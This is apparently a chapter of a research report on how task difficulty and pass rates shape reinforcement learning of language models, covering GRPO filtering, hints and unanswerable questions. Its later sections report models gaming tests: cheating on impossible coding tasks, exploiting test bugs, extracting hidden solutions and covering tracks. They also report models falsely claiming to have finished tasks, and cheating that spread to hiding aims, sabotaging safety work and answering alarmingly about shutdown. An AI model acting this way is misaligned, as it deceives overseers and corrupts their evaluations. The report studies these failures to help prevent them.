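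The two studies define difficulty differently, which makes their findings easier to reconcile. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, such as school grade, which have little to do with what is hard for models. A set of third-grade questions probably includes many that are hard for a model, so training on it covers a wider range of difficulty than the grade suggests. Sorting questions by models' results removes that variety. The amounts of data were also small, with a tenth of a benchmark ranging from about 75 to 1,200 questions, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that hard examples do badly in such small numbers.

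For someone who can label only easy cases, the human measure of difficulty is the relevant one, because people do the labelling. That favours the optimistic result. But it would be sensible to include some cases that people find easy and the model gets wrong, instead of collecting whatever is quickest to label.

All three studies scored answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning or mathematics as right or wrong. None measured whether a model stays honest or follows instructions as cases get harder. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that models behave worse on very hard tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. These figures show that behaviour can depend on difficulty, but not how training on easy cases would affect it.

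Behaviour may carry over from easy cases to hard ones less well than arithmetic does. In easy cases, a reviewer can confirm an honest report, so a model would get the same reward whether it learned to report what is true or what the reviewer will accept. The two rules lead to different reports only when the reviewer can't check, and the training data contain no such cases.

Developers could test this on tasks where a record shows what really happened. For example, a coding agent could run some checks and report the results. A reviewer can verify a report on three checks by reading it, but not a report on three hundred. The computer's log shows whether either report is true. Developers would train one copy of the agent on short reports marked by reviewers and another on long reports marked from the log, and give a third no training. They could then use the share of truthful long reports from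 each copy to calculate Hase and colleagues' ratio for honesty instead of science. Repeating the test at ten lengths would show how far the benefit of the short reports extends.

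## How often a model should succeed in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model learns only from its own attempts, so its pass rate on a task largely determines what it can learn from that task. Researchers have derived two ideal success rates, 85% and 50%, under different assumptions, and people can easily apply the wrong one.

### The 85 percent rule

Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019), in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, studied a learner that sorts items into two classes. In one standard task, most of the dots on a screen move at random while a few drift left or right, and the learner has to name the direction of the drift. Each item gives a signal of size Δ towards the right answer, and easier items have a larger Δ. The learner perceives the signal plus random noise with standard deviation σ, and makes an error whenever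 the noise turns the total negative. If the noise follows a bell curve, the error rate is

$$\text{ER}=\Phi(-\beta\Delta),\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{\sigma}$$

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and β is the learner's precision, which rises with training. The useful quantity is how fast the error rate falls as precision rises:

$$-\frac{\partial\,\text{ER}}{\partial\beta}=\Delta\,\varphi(\beta\Delta)$$

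where φ is the height of the bell curve. On a very easy item, φ(βΔ) is close to zero because the learner is already right. On an item with no signal, Δ is zero and more precision can't help. To find the best difficulty in between, differentiate with respect to Δ and set the result to zero:

$$\varphi(\beta\Delta)\,\big[1-(\beta\Delta)^2\big]=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta\Delta=1$$

The best error rate is therefore Φ(−1), or 15.87%. As the learner becomes more precise, the best items get harder, but the best error rate stays the same. The peak is fairly broad, so the learner still improves at 80% of the maximum rate with 7% errors and at 73% with 31% errors.

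The rule rests on several assumptions:

- There are only two possible answers, so a learner who guesses is right half the time.
- The learner follows the gradient of its own error rate, one item at a time.
- The noise follows a bell curve, and training changes only its width. For two distributions with more extreme values, the best error rate is 18% or 25%.
- The teacher can supply items of any difficulty and adjust them as the learner improves.
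- The best difficulty is the one that produces the fastest improvement at that moment, which need not be the one that leaves the most learning a month later.

Wilson and colleagues checked the rule in simulations of a one-layer network, a two-layer network that classified handwritten digits, and a model of how monkeys learn the dot task. All three learned best at or near 85% correct. No people or animals took part, so the simulations don't show that the rule holds for students. It also doesn't hold for every possible learner. A learner with perfect memory that applied Bayes' theorem to everything it had seen would learn the same from a given set of items in any order.

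### Why one half suits pass-or-fail rewards

A model that writes out a solution to a mathematics problem has far more than two possible answers, and its chance of guessing the right one is close to zero. Most developers train such models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or something similar. GRPO compares the rewards r, each 1 or 0, within a group of attempts at one task and gives each attempt an advantage:

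$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If three of eight attempts pass, each success has an advantage of 1.29 and each failure has −0.77. If only one passes, it has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has −0.38. If all eight get the same result, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

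At a pass rate of p, the variance of the rewards is p(1 − p), the formula behind ZPD Detector, which peaks at one half. The chance that all eight attempts get the same result is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸:

| Pass rate | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the rewards | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Groups that teach nothing | 0.8% | 5.8% | 27% | 66% | 92% |

The table is symmetrical, so a pass rate of 1% wastes as many groups as one of 99%.

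The two ideal rates differ because they assume that learning changes different things. If training directly raises the score z of correct answers, and the pass rate is p = σ(z), where σ is the logistic function, then p rises at a rate of p(1 − p) per unit of z, which is highest when p is one half. The 85 percent rule instead assumes that learning raises the learner's precision, β. Its formula also contains a factor, φ(βΔ), that peaks where the learner is right half the time, but it multiplies this factor by the signal strength, Δ, because more precision doesn't help on an item with no signal, and this moves the peak to 84%.

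For GRPO, one half is the better target, though a developer who aimed for 85% would still get about half of the maximum variance.

### Filtering tasks by pass rate

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on two Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. At each step of training the 3-billion-parameter model, it made 16 attempts at each competition problem. The program kept only problems with a pass rate inside a chosen range, and continued drawing new ones until it had 16. These are the models' average scores on five mathematics tests:

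| Problems kept | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 20.2 | 37.3 |
| All | 26.3 | 39.6 |
| Any with mixed results | 27.3 | 39.9 |
| Pass rate between 0.1 and 0.9 | 28.4 | – |
| Between 0.2 and 0.8 | 29.8 | – |
| Between 0.3 and 0.7 | 30.1 | 41.8 |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 29.9 | – |

The steady rise in scores as the range narrows is more convincing than any single comparison. Training with filters that removed only easy problems or only hard ones gave scores between 23.8 and 25.9, lower than training with no filter. One of these filters removed only problems on which all 16 attempts had failed. Its low score is odd, because GRPO learns nothing from those problems. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. On one of the five tests, the smaller model's scores moved in steps of 3.3 points, so each step was probably a single problem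 out of 30.

Bae and colleagues also offer a proof that one half is best. They consider the ideal model for a reward with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model (this β has nothing to do with precision), and state that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²). The exact value is

$$\ln\!\big(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}\big)-\frac{p}{\beta}$$

With p at one half and β at 1, the exact divergence is 0.120, below the paper's supposed minimum of 0.125. The paper's expression is an approximation that works when the penalty is strong. With a weaker penalty, β at 0.1, the exact divergence peaks at a pass rate of about 10%. The waste from uniform groups is therefore a better argument for a pass rate of one half than this proof.

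Training with a narrow filter takes fewer updates but more attempts. With a range of 0.4 to 0.6, the smaller model passed the unfiltered model's best validation score in less than half the steps, but the program discarded so many problems that the whole run took longer. *SPEED-RL* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reduces this extra work by first screening each problem with four to eight attempts. The model makes the rest of its 24 attempts only if some of these succeed and others fail. With four screening attempts, a problem with a pass rate of 50% gets through 88% of the time, compared with 48% for a problem at 85% and 4% for one at 99%.

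When Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 attempts at each of 1,000 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B never solved 34% of them and the 7-billion-parameter version never solved 26%, so there were many problems to screen out. In one comparison, the larger model reached 45% on a held-out test after 3.6 hours of training with screening and 13.5 hours without it. Across all the comparisons, screening made training 3.3 times as fast on average, with no loss of accuracy. However, the paper opens with a notice from September 2025 that the team is investigating an issue and that the results may change.

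The timing of the pass-rate measurement also matters. In Bae and colleagues' experiments, choosing problems once before training gave scores of 26.3 to 28.4, compared with 29.8 when pass rates were measured continuously and the same range was used. *LearnAlign* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had more success with a single selection, which combined p(1 − p) with the similarity of the problems' gradients. With 1,000 of about 17,000 problems, the model averaged 42.4% on five tests, compared with 44.9% for the full set. Both papers cite Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, although a pass rate without help doesn't measure it.

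Filters built for mathematics could do harm in alignment training. For example, a user on blood thinners might ask whether ibuprofen is fine for a headache. A model that warns the user in 90% of its attempts is not safe enough, but a filter that discards prompts with pass rates above 80% would remove this one. For behaviour that has to be reliable, a developer could instead sample more attempts per prompt. At a pass rate of 99%, a group of 8 attempts has an 8% chance of containing a failure, while a group of 64 has a 47% chance. A single failure among 64 attempts has an advantage of −7.9, so training strongly discourages it.

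### When the checker makes mistakes

So far the checker has always been right. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when it isn't. Let TPR be the share of good answers that the checker passes, and FPR the share of bad answers that it passes. In their simplest model, the true success rate s changes over time like this:

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=\eta\,J\,\frac{s^2(1-s)^2}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}},\qquad J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$$

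Here η is the learning rate, and q = FPR + Js is the share of attempts that the checker passes. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the model improves. With a checker that passes 80% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, the model still learns, only more slowly, but with one that passes 50% of good answers and 60% of bad ones, it gets worse. When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python and added artificial mistakes to the checking, its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

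With a perfect checker, learning in this model is fastest at a success rate of 50%. If the checker errs more often on good answers than on bad ones, or the reverse, that rate shifts slightly. For example, when the checker passes every good answer and 30% of the bad ones, the formula puts the fastest learning at a success rate of 53%.

Such a checker causes more trouble for a filter. A problem that the model never solves would appear to have a pass rate of 30%, so a filter could keep it as usefully difficult even though every apparent success was a wrong answer. If the checker sometimes rejects correct answers, a problem that the model always solves can also look difficult.

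Rad and colleagues conclude that when J is positive, the judge's mistakes slow training without changing where it ends. But they assume every bad answer has the same chance of passing, and real mistakes often follow a pattern. If a judge always passes wrong answers that sound confident and catches all the others, J may be well above zero on average while the model learns to sound confident.

### Choosing the hardest tasks

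*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) seems to contradict the case for a success rate of one half. It compares four ways to choose training problems for a developer who can afford only a tenth of those available. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after GRPO training on the chosen problems.

| Model | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
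|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |

Reward variance explains this result too. Pikus and colleagues counted the training steps in which a group had mixed results. For Qwen3-4B, these made up 34% of steps when it trained on the hardest problems and 4% when it trained on the easiest. Across all the models and selections, this percentage accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the gains. As the model improved, it soon solved the easy problems every time, while the hard ones began to produce mixed results. A developer who chooses tasks once should therefore start with a pass rate below one half, because the rate will rise during training, but one who measures the rate continuously can keep it near one half.

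The difficulty of the whole collection matters too. GSM8K is easy for these models, so even its hardest tenth includes many problems they can solve. The hardest tenth of a set of olympiad problems might include none. Llama-3.1-8B started out weaker, and training it on the hardest tenth beat training it on a random tenth by only one point.

The practical case for the method is weaker than the table suggests. On GSM8K, training on a random tenth of the problems came within five points of training on the hardest tenth for every model. The claim that training on hard problems also helped on a much harder competition rests on a test of 15 questions. Qwen3-4B went from 33% to 40% on it, a difference of one question. To find the hardest problems, Pikus and colleagues had to check five attempts at every problem against the correct answer, which isn't possible for a developer who can't afford answers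 for the whole collection. That developer could perhaps look for problems on which the model's attempts disagree, since that requires no answer key.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, offer a rough guide to when a task is too hard for a model to learn from. They trained very small models on puzzles in which the right action was sometimes rare. Each run learned the action everywhere or not at all, and the odds of learning it depended on the expected number of groups of attempts with at least one success. About 35 such groups gave an even chance. In groups of eight, a pass rate of 1% would produce 35 after about 450 groups, a pass rate of 0.1% would take about 4,400, and a pass rate of zero would never produce any. The threshold shifted with the learning rate and the size of the model, so other models would need their own estimate.

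### What training can lose on the hardest tasks

A model can get worse at some tasks even as its average pass rate rises. Imagine a model that solves geometry problems either with coordinates or with classical constructions. Of 100 problems, 80 can be solved only with coordinates and 20 only with constructions, and the model uses coordinates 60% of the time. On its first attempt, it solves 56 problems on average. Because coordinates earn more rewards, training might raise their share to 95%. The model would then solve 77 problems on its first attempt, but its success rate on the 20 construction problems would fall from 40% to 5%. With ten attempts at each problem, it would have solved nearly all 100 before training, but only about 88 afterward.

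Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), proves that when each strategy is the only one that can solve certain problems, any update that raises average success on the first attempt lowers success on at least one problem. If the hardest problems can also be solved only by strategies that do worse than average overall, the original model overtakes the trained one once both get enough attempts.

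The title is broader than the theorem, which has an important exception. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, the model can switch to it without doing worse on any of them. Liu also assumes a fixed set of strategies, so a model can't discover a new one during training. The further conclusion that reinforcement learning can't extend what a model can solve follows partly from that assumption.

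Liu compares the theorem with published results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a hard mathematics test. The trained model led the original by 14.9 percentage points with one attempt per problem and by 3.0 with 64, but was 0.8 points behind with 256. That deficit is too small to prove much, but the shrinking lead fits the theorem. On an easier test, the trained model never fell behind. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GRPO pushed a small model's success rates on individual GSM8K problems towards 0 or 1 over 50 passes through the data. A different training objective gradually raised the rates while keeping them spread out.

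Someone who asks a chatbot for advice usually gets one reply, so success within 256 attempts matters little to them, but they would notice a drop like the one from 40% to 5%. A customer service model may learn that an apology and a refund satisfy most complaints, and almost stop correcting the few customers who are mistaken, yet its average score would rise. To catch this, the developer should record pass rates for each kind of case before and after training, and keep testing the cases that a filter has removed.

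### Graded judgements

No program can check whether a condolence letter is tactful. For tasks like this, developers can write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and have a language model score each reply against it. In GRPO, the total score replaces the reward of 1 or 0.

Graded scores seldom tie, so few groups have a variance of zero. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. If four replies score 90 and four score 91, their advantages are −1 and 1, the same as if four had scored 20 and four had scored 80. When all the replies are about equally good, training may therefore reinforce only inconsistencies in the judge's scoring. A developer can check for this by having the judge score one reply many times. If those scores have a standard deviation of 5, and the scores of different replies in a group have a standard deviation of 6, the real differences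 between replies have a standard deviation of only √(36 − 25), or about 3.3.

In *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026) make a prompt harder once the model's replies to it stop differing in quality. Before each pass through the data, a second model, the tutor, compares two replies to each prompt. If they are equally good and neither has a real weakness, the tutor adds one requirement to the prompt and matching criteria to the rubric, leaving the original wording and criteria unchanged.

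They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 4,000 prompts from real conversations, with Qwen3-8B as both tutor and judge. A different model then scored the results on three tests of following complex instructions.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1 |
| Fixed prompts and rubrics | 50.5 |
| Prompts made harder in advance, whatever the model could do | 50.2 |
| Fixed prompts, with rubrics adapted to the model | 51.0 |
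| Prompts adapted by the tutor | 52.0 |

The gain over fixed prompts is only 1.5 points. Kim and colleagues scored each model five times, which shows that the scoring is stable but not whether a second training run would give the same result. Their other comparisons suggest that the choice of prompts matters. On a slightly different average, the tutor's method scored 43.2, compared with 42.1 for adding a requirement to every prompt and 42.8 for adding one to the same share of prompts at random. Choosing the prompts with the lowest variance in their scores, the direct counterpart of filtering by p(1 − p), scored 42.5, which may be partly due to the judge's inconsistency.

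One of their examples suggests that making a prompt harder could also teach a model to invent facts. The prompt asked for a friendly email that welcomes an employee back and explains that company policy requires a doctor's note for absences of more than two days. All the replies scored 100. The tutor then added that the email must give the specific name of the policy, and scores on the original criteria spread out, with an average of 92.5 and a standard deviation of 14.9. But the user had never named the policy. The reply that Kim and colleagues present as a success contains the placeholder "[Company Policy Name]", which is honest. A judge that checked only for a name might give full marks to a reply that invented one, and training would then reward the invention. Before using such a prompt, the developer should check that an honest reply can meet the new requirement.

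The tests measured how well the model follows instructions. Adding instructions is a natural way to make that harder, but it is less suited to candour. Suppose a best man asks whether his wedding speech is ready, and in all eight replies the model warns him that the joke about the groom's ex-wife will hurt people. An 80-word limit would make the reply harder to write without making candour harder. If he adds that he has rehearsed the speech for weeks and just needs encouragement, the model may omit the warning from some replies. Training could then use the difference between the replies to correct the model. Adding instructions also only makes prompts harder, so if none of the eight replies had mentioned the joke, the developer would need another way to help the model.

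## Problems a model cannot solve: hints, guessing and cheating

A developer training a travel assistant might ask it for a train journey that reaches York before 9 a.m. and costs less than £40. A program checks each answer, and all eight attempts fail. Such a journey may exist, but only with separate tickets for two parts of the route, which the model never suggests. Perhaps no such journey exists, or perhaps the program is using last year's timetable and rejecting correct answers. The pass rate is zero in each case, but the developer should respond differently to each.

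### When every attempt fails

GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing from a task on which they all fail. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* names three other algorithms with the same limitation. Such failures are common. In one training run in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026), all four attempts failed in 55% of the 800 logged groups. In *POPE* (2026), Qu, Setlur and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 32 attempts at each problem in a large mathematics collection, and it solved fewer than half of the problems even once.

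A run of failures doesn't prove that the pass rate is zero. If the pass rate is p, the chance that K independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^K. As *I-SDPO* (2026) points out, 16 attempts at a task with a pass rate of 10% will all fail 18.5% of the time. At a pass rate of 2%, even 128 attempts will all fail about 8% of the time. More attempts may therefore solve some of these tasks, but they soon require a lot of compute.

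### Giving the model the start of a solution

Qu and colleagues collected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times out of 128, along with solutions written by people. They then trained the model as follows:

1. They cut each solution off at several evenly spaced points and had the model continue from each one. They kept the shortest beginning from which it reached the right answer at least once. If none worked, they used a random beginning less than a quarter of the length of the solution.
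2. They made a second version of each problem, with this beginning and an instruction to study it and complete the solution.
3. They ran GRPO on equal numbers of original and hinted problems. The reward depended on the final answer, and the model never trained on the human text as a target.

Practice with a hint can help a model solve the same problem without the hint. Suppose a solution needs two ideas and the model has a 1% chance of finding each. It will solve the problem once in 10,000 attempts. If a hint supplies the first idea, it will succeed once in 100 attempts, which is frequent enough for training to begin. Once training has raised the chance of finding the second idea to 50%, the model will solve the original problem once in 200 attempts, even if it is no better at finding the first idea.

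These are the percentages of the hard problems that the model solved without hints after different kinds of training:

| Training | First attempt | Within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 |
| Imitating the full human solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 |
| GRPO on the hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 |
| The same, with hints | 15.5 | 42.5 |
| GRPO on the hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2 | 25.1 |
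| The same, with hints | 14.0 | 36.4 |

The model could therefore solve some of the problems later without help. But ordinary GRPO also made a lot of progress, so some of the pass rates must have been above zero. Hints raised the success rate by only two percentage points on the first attempt, but by almost ten within 16 attempts. They helped most when the training set also contained many easy problems, which held back progress on the hard ones when there were no hints.

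The table covers problems from the training set. On new problems from a 2025 competition, the model's first-attempt score was 31.0% after GRPO on the hard problems and 37.8% when the training included hints.

Qu and colleagues also tried telling the model not to repeat or rephrase any part of the hint. It then solved more problems with hints but fewer without them. They think restating the given steps had helped the model connect them to its own way of starting a problem. This resembles a desirable difficulty, because the instruction improved performance during practice but reduced what the model could later do alone.

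### Adjusting the help and taking it away

*Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explicitly borrows the idea of scaffolding from education. The model gets no hints during the first 15% of training, since it may fail some problems at first only because it hasn't learned the answer format. After that, if every attempt at a problem fails, the model gets a hint that names a relevant concept or formula. If it still fails, it gets an outline of a plan and, if that doesn't help, a concrete step of the calculation. The first success replaces one of the failed attempts in the group, so GRPO has a success to compare with the failures.

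Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 50.9% on seven tests after this training, compared with 45.2% after ordinary GRPO. The largest gain, on a competition with 30 problems, came from four extra correct answers. Zhang and colleagues also found that training became unstable if they calculated the update as though the model had succeeded without the hint. Deleting a hint from the record is therefore a risky way to withdraw help in reinforcement learning.

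Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, adjusts hint length throughout training. Every ten steps, the program measures the model's success rate and makes the hints longer or shorter to bring it back towards 50%. Harder problems get slightly longer hints than easier ones. Over the last fifth of training, the program reduces the maximum hint length to zero.

Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 22.8% of new problems from the same hard collection. With equal training compute, it reached 30.1% with ordinary GRPO, 36.2% with hints of fixed length and 48.2% with adjusted hints. Adjusted hints also raised success within 16 attempts to 56.3%, compared with 35.1% for ordinary GRPO, so the model had not just become more reliable at a narrower range of problems, the loss that Liu describes. It now solved, on the first attempt and without help, about 17% of the problems it had failed in all 16 attempts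 before training, though some of those may have started with a pass rate of several per cent. Beliaev is the only author and has not released the training code, so it would be good for another team to repeat the result.

The experiment also compared the 50% target with other target success rates. Targets of 12.5% and 87.5% gave scores of 41.9% and 43.8%, while targets between 37.5% and 62.5% gave results too close to tell apart.

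Beliaev's rule resembles the contingent help that Wood and colleagues tested, which had no advantage in the large replication with three-year-olds. But for the model, adjusted hints were 12 points better than fixed ones. One possible reason for the difference is that a child can learn something from a demonstration or a failed attempt, while GRPO needs both successes and failures. The model can therefore learn from a task only if the amount of help is about right.

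Forcing the hints to disappear at the end mattered less. Without that step, the model still scored 44.8% on unaided problems, and the difference of 3.4 points is only slightly larger than the margin of error. The hints would have become shorter anyway as the model improved.

The hints differ from scaffolding in other ways. Like Cui and Sachan's examples, they can't respond to a particular mistake, and someone has to write a solution in advance. Qu and colleagues add that hints may not be enough when a model lacks the knowledge a problem requires.

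In alignment training, the hint could be a reminder rather than part of an answer. Suppose a tenant asks for a letter demanding her whole deposit back, and mentions that she burned the carpet. If none of the model's replies warns her that the landlord may charge her for the damage, the developer could add "Check whether anything she says weakens her claim" to half of the training prompts. The rest should stay as they are, since real tenants won't include that sentence.

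### Easier problems as stepping stones

When no one has a solution to break into parts, a developer can look for easier problems that lead towards the hard one. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) prompts a model to write three of them, such as a special case with small numbers or a part of the problem whose result would be useful.

In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to write practice problems for another. The teacher wrote questions with answers, and the student trained on them for ten steps. The teacher's reward was the student's improvement on real problems, each of which the original model had failed on all 128 attempts. The teacher never saw those problems.

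The researchers kept half of the real problems for testing. After direct training on the other half, the student solved 9.6% of the test problems within 32 attempts. When the training also included the teacher's questions, it solved about 19%. Its success rate on the first attempt rose much less in absolute terms, from 0.5% to about 2%. The teacher's questions produced about three-quarters as much improvement as a set of 6,750 real problems, most of them easier.

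In another version of the experiment, the teacher earned rewards for writing moderately difficult questions. These questions helped less and covered a much narrower range of ideas, although more of them had correct answers (55% compared with 33%). One of the three teachers trained this way produced questions that led to little or no progress. Moderate difficulty was therefore a poor substitute for checking whether the student had learned anything useful. Although most of the more useful questions lacked correct answers, alignment data still needs care, because a wrong answer there could teach the behaviour the developer wants to prevent.

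Easier problems don't always help. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), adding easy examples worked on a graph-search task where changes to the algorithm had failed. But in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), chains of easy, medium and hard versions of a programming problem gave only modest and inconsistent benefits over unrelated problems of the same difficulty. The easy problems that Qu and colleagues added did harm. In their smaller experiment with one hard problem and one easy one, an unrelated easy problem slowed learning much more than a related one, although both were equally easy for the model. What the easier problem has in common with the hard one seems to matter at least as much as how easy it is.

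Developers can also give partial credit. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes programming tasks on which no attempt passed every test. Rewarding the share of tests passed gave the model something to learn from at first, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, when fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test. The researchers therefore used partial credit only as a warm-up, then switched to rewarding complete success. Partial credit also rewards answers that miss the goal, which is partly why it has to be temporary. If the travel assistant earned half a point for any journey under £40, it could learn to suggest trains that arrive in York at noon.

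### Questions with no answer

If no journey meets the passenger's requirements, the assistant should say so. Reinforcement learning can make a model less likely to do this. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on competition mathematics and then gave them questions that had no answer. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply to 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after.

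Song and colleagues then used OpenAI's o3-mini to turn some of the training problems into unanswerable ones, for example by deleting a necessary number or making a condition vague. They replaced 10% of the training data with these problems. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the results were as follows:

| Test | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems: said "I don't know" | 8% | 85% |
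| Unanswerable factual questions: said "I don't know" | 9% | 99% |
| School mathematics: correct | 90% | 85% |
| Competition mathematics (AMC): correct | 57% | 50% |

The rewards explain both the benefit and the cost. On an answerable problem, a correct answer earned 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned 0. On an unanswerable problem, only "I don't know" earned 1. Let u be the chance that a problem is unanswerable, as far as the model can tell, and let p be its chance of getting the problem right if there is an answer. On average, "I don't know" earns u and an attempt earns (1 − u)p, so giving up pays better when

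$$p<\frac{u}{1-u}$$

If the training data contain no unanswerable problems (u = 0), giving up never gives a higher expected reward than answering. If 10% are unanswerable and the model can't tell which, it does best to give up whenever p is below about 11%, even though it will lose some answers it would have got right. If half are unanswerable, a model that can't tell them apart does best never to answer. To avoid giving up on problems it could solve, the model has to learn to recognize when information is missing.

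It is unclear how well the models learned to do that. All five tests with answerable questions were in mathematics, so a model that says "I don't know" to 99% of unanswerable factual questions may also say it to many factual questions that it could answer. The training data also had mistakes. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's problems and found that only about 87% were truly unanswerable. The right share of unanswerable problems in the training data also depends on the model. With 10%, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B still almost never said "I don't know" to unanswerable mathematics problems, but with 30% it did so on most unanswerable questions.

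Gekhman and colleagues found that training on unfamiliar facts can also lead a model to give false answers. Here the training answers were correct, and the problem was a reward that scored an honest "I don't know" no higher than a wrong guess.

### Tests that only a cheat can pass

Guessing an answer to an impossible question earns a reward only if the checker accepts it. Programming tasks can offer a more reliable way to cheat, because the model can often see or edit the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures how often models cheat in this way. It uses tasks from the existing collections LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, with the tests changed to contradict the instructions. For example, the task might be to write a program that adds 20% tax to a price, while a test requires £25 for a £20 item instead of the correct £24. The model can pass only by breaking the instructions, perhaps with a special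 rule for £20, or by tampering with the test, so its pass rate is also its cheating rate.

GPT-5 had the highest cheating rate, at 76%, and stronger models generally cheated more often. The 45% that Bowkis and colleagues cite for the newer Claude Opus 4.7 may come from different tasks and instructions. The instructions matter because a model that follows the tests might be making an honest mistake if it wasn't clearly told that the instructions take priority.

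Models also cheat on tasks that have a legitimate solution. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to cover its tracks. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon. This is the length of the software tasks a model can complete about half the time, measured in hours of human work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the estimate rose to over 270 hours if METR counted cheating as success. The lowest estimate was 11.3 hours, and METR didn't consider any of the figures reliable.

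These tests of finished models do not show how the behaviour arose. But training on an impossible task is an efficient way to teach cheating. If a model cheats in 1% of its attempts at such a task, about 8% of groups of eight attempts will contain at least one cheat. A lone cheat is the group's only success, so GRPO reinforces it strongly. As cheating becomes more common, the pass rate moves towards one half, and a filter for tasks of medium difficulty will start to select the task. The US standards agency NIST warns that developers have to design training tasks carefully to prevent this kind of reward hacking.

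### Whether cheating spreads

Experiments in 2025 showed that models can start to misbehave in other ways after learning to cheat on tests. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning on tasks where they knew those methods would work. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to hide its aims and to sabotage work on AI safety, though it hadn't been trained to do either. Another team fine-tuned models on mostly harmless examples of exploiting a grader, and some of those models then gave alarming answers to unrelated questions, such as how they would respond to being shut down.

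Closing the loopholes prevented the problem. Ordinary safety training on conversations made the Anthropic model behave well in conversation but left much of the misconduct in other tasks. More varied safety training worked better. Telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable for that task also helped. The model still cheated, but the cheating spread much less to other behaviour. A likely explanation is that rewarding forbidden cheating also rewards a general disregard for what people want, whereas rewarding permitted cheating doesn't.

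The researchers deliberately gave the models loopholes or examples of how to use them, so their results show that cheating can spread, but not how often it spreads when a developer is trying to prevent it.

### Screening tasks before training

The train journey to York shows how these problems differ. A faulty check needs two rows because it can make mistakes in either direction.

| Cause | Example | What the model may learn | What the developer can do |
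|---|---|---|---|
| The task is too hard | The journey needs two tickets | Nothing, until an attempt succeeds | Add a hint or related easier tasks, or save the task for later |
| The task is impossible | No such journey exists | To invent one, if the program accepts it | Reward a reply that says so, or remove the task |
| The check rejects good answers | The program uses an old timetable | Nothing, or to give outdated answers | Correct the check |
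| The check accepts bad answers | The program doesn't check that the train exists | To invent trains | Correct the check |

To tell these cases apart, the developer can start by giving the program an answer that a person knows to be right. If the program rejects it, the check is faulty or contradicts the instructions. If the program accepts it, the task is possible, and the model probably needs help. The developer should also try some obviously bad answers, such as a train that doesn't exist. When no one can produce a correct answer, more attempts by the model won't show whether the task is impossible or only very hard, so it is safer to leave the task out.

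Screening matters most for the tasks that look hardest. In a collection of 1,000 tasks, 30 might be broken, either because they are impossible or because their check rejects every good answer. If the model also fails every attempt at 270 of the other tasks, the broken ones make up 3% of the collection but 10% of the tasks with no successes. A developer who selects the hardest tasks will therefore get a higher proportion of broken ones.

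If a developer keeps some impossible tasks to teach honesty, the training data should also include similar tasks that are possible. Otherwise the travel assistant could earn full marks by telling every passenger that there is no suitable train.

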